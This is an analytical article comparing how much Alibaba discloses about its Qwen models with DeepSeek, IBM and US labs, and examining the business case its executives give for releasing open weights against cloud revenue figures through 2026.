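Anthropic goes from 20 points ahead of Alibaba to five points behind. OpenAI drops to last place, and it earns its only point for data or compute by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. So the overall ranking doesn't reliably show which company tells researchers the most about its models.

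Even so, Alibaba's technical disclosure satisfied barely a quarter of the 40 indicators. Its advantage over the closed labs comes mostly from disclosing the architecture, weights and training stages. Alibaba published Qwen3's weights but disclosed about as little about its data and compute as some closed labs did about theirs. On the 29 indicators for data and compute, Alibaba has four points, Anthropic three and Google between six and eight. Google wrote its own report, which probably helped its score.

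US labs sometimes explain why they withhold information. Google told the index team that exact compute figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and Anthropic marked 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Alibaba's file generally records only that the team found no information for the indicators on which the company disclosed nothing. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their training data, and that heavy spending on computing makes them more secretive about it. They don't think this explains everything, because IBM faced similar pressures and still satisfied all 34 input indicators.

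### DeepSeek gives the cost, Alibaba doesn't

Alibaba and DeepSeek score the same on 88 of the 100 indicators, which ties them for the most similar pair in the index. Of the other 12, DeepSeek satisfied nine and Alibaba three. The most useful differences concern compute.

| | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | About 36 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Hardware | Not given | 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for V3, 512 for R1 |
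| GPU hours | Given only for an experiment on the 8B model | 2.788 million for V3, about 147,000 more for R1 |
| Cost of computing | Not given | $5.576 million for V3, $294,000 more for R1 |

DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* lists the GPU counts, hours and cost of this stage, and outsiders can check that the figures are consistent. DeepSeek ran 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It used another 5,000 GPU hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU hours, or about $294,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3.

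Nobody can do this check for Qwen3, because Alibaba published none of these figures for its full training.

DeepSeek got no point for cost because its figures cover only the rental value of the chips, not staff, data or other expenses. It also got no point for the amount of compute because it reported GPU hours instead of arithmetic operations. Both decisions follow the index's rules, but as a result the six-point gap understates how much more DeepSeek has said about the expense of training.

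DeepSeek was also more direct than Qwen about whether its models had learned from OpenAI's. It said that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. Outsiders can't confirm this without the data, but the claim is specific. The Qwen2.5 report attributes some fine-tuning instructions to unnamed "LLMs".

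DeepSeek is still not a good example of openness about data. It scored the same as Alibaba on data acquisition and data properties, and neither company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. After R1's release, Britain's Open Data Institute asked where the model's data had come from.

### Safety disclosure

Alibaba's disclosure falls furthest behind that of US labs on safety. Alibaba scored zero on the ten indicators for risks and model mitigations, while DeepSeek scored two points, OpenAI and Anthropic seven each, and IBM nine. US labs usually publish this material in a system card, a document released with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were among only four companies that measured their models' risks before release and published the results at launch. For Qwen3, Stanford found no list of the risks Alibaba had considered, no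 risk test results and no mention of outside evaluators.

These zeros don't prove that Alibaba skipped safety testing. A company can get the point for several of these indicators by stating that it had no outside evaluators or took no measures against risk, so Alibaba's zeros show that it said nothing. People who download Qwen3 have to find out for themselves how it handles dangerous requests. Alibaba did get two points for protections such as a content-moderation service and its cloud platform's security features, but these don't come with the weights.

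Large US companies don't always document their models well either. Meta got only one of the ten points, and Google got three. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that the delay drew attention from British lawmakers. Meta did disclose some information about Llama 4 that Alibaba omitted for Qwen3, including pre-training compute (7.38 million GPU hours) and estimated emissions (1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent).

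In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say on what went into its system cards. It said outside evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but results from testing before release were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed its approval. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

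Anyone can test an open-weights model and publish the results without permission, which is an advantage over reading OpenAI's summary of someone else's tests. But this testing happens after release, when Alibaba can no longer recall downloaded copies. A system card published at launch would complement open weights well, but few developers offered both in 2025.

### What fuller disclosure looks like

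IBM's score of 95 points shows how much a company can disclose. It was the only one of the 13 companies to release its training code, and the only one to name the sources of its licensed data. It also put the total cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Granite is a much smaller model than Qwen3-235B-A22B, so IBM may have had less to lose by sharing these details with rivals. It also sells mainly to businesses, which often want to know what a model was trained on before they build products with it.

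The index leaves out nonprofits, so it has no score for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the weights, the training data and code, and intermediate versions saved during training, which is much closer to the strict meaning of open source. Someone who suspects that an OLMo model was trained on a test question can search the training data for it, which Wu and colleagues couldn't do with Qwen.

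### How far the scores apply to newer models

All these scores are for models that were current in May 2025. Alibaba had no earlier score for comparison, and the trend is hard to interpret even for other companies. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter.

Wan and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to improve disclosure about training data. The law requires developers that offer models in the EU to publish a summary of what they trained on, with penalties from August 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta hadn't signed the law's voluntary code of practice, but the summary requirement still applies to them.

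Alibaba's documents have since become less detailed. Under the 2025 rules, Alibaba would probably lose its points for data size and for the sources and purpose of synthetic data with Qwen3.8-Max, because the launch documents don't disclose the training data. It would keep the points for open weights and detailed architecture. With Qwen4-Max, it would lose the point for open weights and, without a public configuration file, probably the one for architecture too.

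## Why do Eddie Wu and Joe Tsai say Alibaba releases Qwen's weights?

Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba and its cloud unit, and Joe Tsai, its co-founder and chairman, have both given two main reasons for releasing Qwen's weights. They say free models let more people and companies use AI, and that some of those users later pay for Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba publishes its cloud revenue, so outsiders can partly test the second argument. That revenue has grown fast, but a shortage of AI computing would explain much of the growth even if Alibaba had kept Qwen's weights private.

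### Wider access and lower costs

Tsai made the access argument at the World Governments Summit in February 2025 and in an op-ed published at the same time. According to Thailand4's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI Development* (2025), he expected open models to "democratize" AI because smaller companies could build useful applications on them. He also expected applications based on smaller models to spread, since they cost less to run. In March, at CNBC's Converge Live forum in Singapore, he said the contest that matters is between open and closed models, not between countries. According to Alibaba (2025), his point was that anyone can adapt a free model, including in ways the largest technology companies haven't thought of.

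At the University of Hong Kong that November, Tsai said open models lower costs, which suits countries short of money and skilled people. This argument is most convincing for Qwen's small models, because a company in a poor country can run a 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary hardware, but not Qwen3.8-Max. It also doesn't explain what Alibaba gets in return. When his interviewer, Tang Heiwai, asked how the company makes money "by being so generous", Tsai replied that it doesn't make money from AI, meaning the models themselves.

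Wu's best-known explanation is that Alibaba made Qwen open so that it could become the "Android" of the AI era. He said this in his keynote at Alibaba's Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives in English translation. He predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems, and he expected open models to create far more value and reach far more uses than closed ones.

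In the speech, Wu compared using models through an API to the mainframe era, when many people shared one distant computer. He listed problems such as weak privacy, slow responses and a lack of long-term memory, and predicted that models would run on all kinds of devices. Running a model on a device requires downloadable weights, so this is a good reason to release small models, but it has little bearing on the largest ones, which are too big to fit on a phone.

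At the same conference, Wu said "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen" (Alibaba, 2025). But Alibaba also launched Qwen3-Max there and offered it only through its own services, so even then the commitment didn't cover every Qwen model.

### Zhou Jingren on feedback and risk

Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's chief technology officer and the main decision-maker on Qwen's open releases, said in April 2025 that open release both spreads the technology and improves it. He told the Chinese outlet LatePost that businesses can try a free model without hesitation, and that their feedback and the work of outside developers help the technology advance. Pandaily published a translation of the interview in *The Mind Behind Qwen3*.

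LatePost asked Zhou about a remark by Harry Shum, a former Microsoft colleague, that the leading company stays closed and the second-place company opens up. Zhou said that staying closed is the greater risk, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often develops faster. He cited Android and Spark, a widely used open-source system for processing large amounts of data.

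If Zhou is right, a developer that keeps its model closed will eventually face free rivals of similar quality and won't have a community of its own. How much that matters depends on how long it takes. Even a six-month lead could be worth a lot of money, and a company could sell a model during that time and release it afterwards. Spark is also an imperfect precedent, because outside programmers can correct its code and send back the changes but can't contribute to Qwen's pre-training in the same way. They can build on the finished model, report problems and publish techniques for the Qwen team to adopt.

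In these statements, neither Wu nor Tsai gave scientific transparency or reproducibility as a reason for releasing the weights. In his keynote, Wu thanked developers at length but didn't mention letting researchers check Alibaba's results or rebuild its models. Zhou came closest when he said open source lets talented people around the world take part in innovation. But he described the requirements for good open-sourcing in terms of ease of use, such as offering sizes that suit phones, cars and company servers.

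### From a free download to a cloud bill

Tsai said at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026 that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones, unlike "full-stack" companies, which also sell computing. He said Alibaba earns money because people train, develop and run their models on its infrastructure, according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). Wu made a similar argument on the earnings call of 20 August 2026, eight days after Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. He said a thriving open-source ecosystem increases demand for Alibaba's cloud, creating a "virtuous cycle", according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*.

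The cycle would work roughly like this:

1. A developer downloads a Qwen model and tries it without paying or signing a contract.
2. If it works well, the developer builds a product around it, perhaps training it further on private data. Switching to another model would now mean repeating some of that work.
3. The product attracts users, and serving them takes more computing power than the developer owns.
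4. The developer rents it from Alibaba, either by paying for each token from a model that Alibaba hosts or by renting chips to run its own copy. It may also need storage, databases and networking.
5. Alibaba spends part of the income on the next Qwen model, which attracts more developers.

Tsai compared this to staying in a hotel. Most people would rather rent a room than build one, and they may pay extra for room service. The software writer Joel Spolsky described the general strategy in 2002 as "commoditizing your complement," in which a company makes one product cheap or free so that people buy more of a product used with it.

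The fourth step is the weakest. Google could give away Android and still earn money because Android helped make its search engine the default on phones. Qwen's weights don't tie users to Alibaba in the same way. A developer in Berlin can download a Qwen model and pay Amazon to run it. Alibaba is more likely to get that business in China, where its cloud has about 36% of the market. It has also tried to win business abroad by selling Qwen through its cloud to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

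The licence for Qwen3.8-Max also fits this explanation. It restricts larger companies that sell access to models, which makes it harder for a rival cloud provider to collect the income from the most expensive model Alibaba releases for free.

### The August 2026 figures

In the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 45% from a year earlier. In its results statement, Alibaba (2026) said that Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times and that the open-source strategy was turning adoption into "cloud monetization opportunities". But the segment that includes the model labs made a loss of about RMB 13.9 billion on adjusted EBITA, a measure of profit before interest, taxes and amortisation.

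The table compares that quarter with the latest quarter and the quarter a year before the latest. The figures for September 2026 come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and the 29% comes from Alibaba's results for the 2025 quarter, before it reorganised its segments. The profits marked "about" are calculated from the reported growth and exchange rates.

| Quarter ending | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
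|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in cloud revenue from outside customers | 29% | 45% | 64% |
| Cloud profit (adjusted EBITA) | about RMB 4.0 billion | about RMB 5.6 billion | RMB 8.8 billion |
| AI labs and applications loss (adjusted EBITA) | RMB 3.4 billion | RMB 13.9 billion | RMB 10.5 billion |

In the June quarter, the labs and applications segment lost about two and a half times what the cloud earned. By the September quarter, it was losing about 1.2 times as much. So even if open weights had brought in all of the cloud's profit, that profit wouldn't have covered the segment's losses in either quarter.

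The losses don't measure the cost of releasing weights either. The segment also includes the Qwen consumer app and QwenWork, an AI assistant for offices, and Alibaba blamed the June loss partly on the cost of running the app. Alibaba would have paid to train its models whether or not it released them. The cost of releasing the weights is the money that users would otherwise have paid for access, which doesn't appear in any accounts.

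Downloads and cloud revenue rose together. Alibaba counted 600 million downloads by September 2025, over 1 billion by February 2026 and 3 billion by August. (Rai's article puts all 3 billion in the preceding six months, which doesn't fit Alibaba's earlier figures.) But both would probably have risen anyway, because interest in AI was growing everywhere. Cloud sales may also have led to some of the downloads, as customers discovered Qwen through Alibaba's cloud service.

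On the August call, an executive whom the transcript doesn't name described a simpler cause. Demand for running AI models had grown exponentially since late 2025, the executive said, and the shortage of AI computing would last until at least 2030. Alibaba could therefore charge more when customers signed or renewed contracts. A cloud company with plenty of chips would have done well in this market without releasing any models.

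The shortage also weakens the virtuous cycle for now. If Alibaba is already selling nearly all its computing power, more interest from Qwen developers can raise prices but can't do much to increase the amount it sells. On 19 November, Wu forecast cloud growth of 30% to 45% for the following year, and 饶 reports that he cited new export controls on computing power and uncertain supplies. At least in the short term, chip supply seems to limit growth more than the number of developers does.

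The timing gives Wu's argument little support. The weights of Qwen3.8-Max can't have contributed to the 45% growth, because Alibaba published them six weeks after the quarter ended. Growth also sped up in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba was keeping its largest new models closed. That's only weak evidence against the cycle, though, because smaller Qwen models remained free and a developer might take a year to go from downloading a model to spending heavily on cloud services.

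The revenue categories also don't show how much Alibaba earns from customers running downloaded copies of Qwen. Wu said the company's model and application services, which include pay-per-token access, were earning at an annual rate of more than RMB 16 billion by August. All AI-related products had been earning at an annual rate of RMB 49.5 billion in the June quarter. Much of the rest presumably came from renting computing power, both to customers running downloaded copies of Qwen and to those running other models or training their own.

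To test the claim, Alibaba could count the new cloud customers who had first used a downloaded Qwen model, and compare their spending with that of similar customers who hadn't. Neither the results statement nor the August call included a figure like that. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reported the later 64% rise and repeated Alibaba's explanation that customers were adopting more AI-related products, but either an open or a closed model could have had that effect.

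I think the cycle probably exists, since free models attract developers and some of them must rent computing from Alibaba. But we can't tell from the published figures whether it accounts for 2% of the growth or 20%.

### Earning money from rivals' models

Alibaba's cloud business also makes money from other companies' models. Wu said in August that Alibaba was running both Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on machines built around its own Zhenwu M890 chips. Zhou said in 2025 that a cloud service should offer several models and let customers choose, and that this was why Alibaba had supported DeepSeek's models from the start.

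An analyst from CITIC asked on the August call how much of this business came from other developers' models, and whether the growing number of open models would hurt profits. The unnamed executive said Qwen still brought in most of the revenue, but third-party models' share was "also not small", and gross margins on the two were "very comparable". The executive added that customers often want several models with different strengths, so a flourishing open ecosystem is "highly favorable" to a cloud provider.

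This answer helps explain why Alibaba likes open models, but it weakens the case for releasing its own. If hosting Kimi K3 earns about the same margin as hosting Qwen, Alibaba can profit from Moonshot's open weights without releasing Qwen's. For the virtuous cycle to work, releasing Qwen's weights would have to bring Alibaba some further benefit, such as developers who would otherwise have gone to another cloud.

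The executive said that Alibaba also has other reasons for developing its own models, including its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-like general abilities. In an earlier answer, the executive said that having its own leading models gives Alibaba "strong pricing power" over computing. That pricing power could shrink if every competitor could host the same model, so it's partly a reason to keep the best one closed.

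### Why Alibaba opened one Max model and closed the next

In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was shifting its AI strategy towards revenue. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a strong advocate of open source, left the company, and Alibaba released some of its newest models only as paid services. Observers speculated that Alibaba was giving up on open weights. Tsai had suggested in a speech in Dubai that the company could make money and keep its models open, but Qwen3-Max was already closed by then.

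The release of Qwen3.8-Max in August went against this trend, and competition is a likely reason. Developers could already get Kimi K3, a free model of similar scale, even on Alibaba's own cloud. Rai reported that Meta and Nvidia had also released new open models in recent weeks as competition for developers intensified. Zhou had warned about this situation, in which a closed model faces free alternatives that are nearly as good. But when Wu announced the release on the call, he talked about the virtuous cycle and didn't mention competition.

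A JPMorgan analyst then asked whether opening the flagship meant that future profits would come mainly from computing rather than models. The unnamed executive called this highly uncertain, but expected most of the value to go to chips and cloud infrastructure in the short term. On that view, giving away a model costs Alibaba relatively little, because customers will pay mostly for the computing.

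In the long-term part of the answer, the executive called selling model access through APIs a "short-term transitional approach". Once AI reaches or approaches AGI, the executive expected companies to earn much more by using it to do research and deliver finished products. The executive stressed that this was a personal opinion and that people inside Alibaba disagreed. A company that expects its models to do such valuable work has a good reason to keep the best ones to itself rather than release their weights.

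Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max three months later without releasing the weights, and doesn't appear to have explained why. Wu presented the model on the 19 November earnings call, three days after the launch. 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026) gives his prepared remarks in Chinese. He praised the model's coding and ability to carry out tasks, and said Apple would launch AI features built on Qwen for Chinese users in December. He didn't mention open source, the virtuous cycle or the decision to keep the weights closed.

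Discussing whether applications or models would matter more in future, Wu said on the call that the two would develop together, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*. He doubted that an application could keep its users for long without a distinctive and stronger model behind it. If many applications run on the same model, he said, users can easily replace one with another.

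This would be a sensible reason to withhold weights, but it isn't an official explanation, because Wu wasn't talking about weights. Alibaba sells QwenWork and is trying to make money from the Qwen app. If it released Qwen4-Max's weights, other companies could build competing products on the same model. Those competitors would include the small companies that Tsai wanted to help in 2025 by giving them free frontier models to build on.
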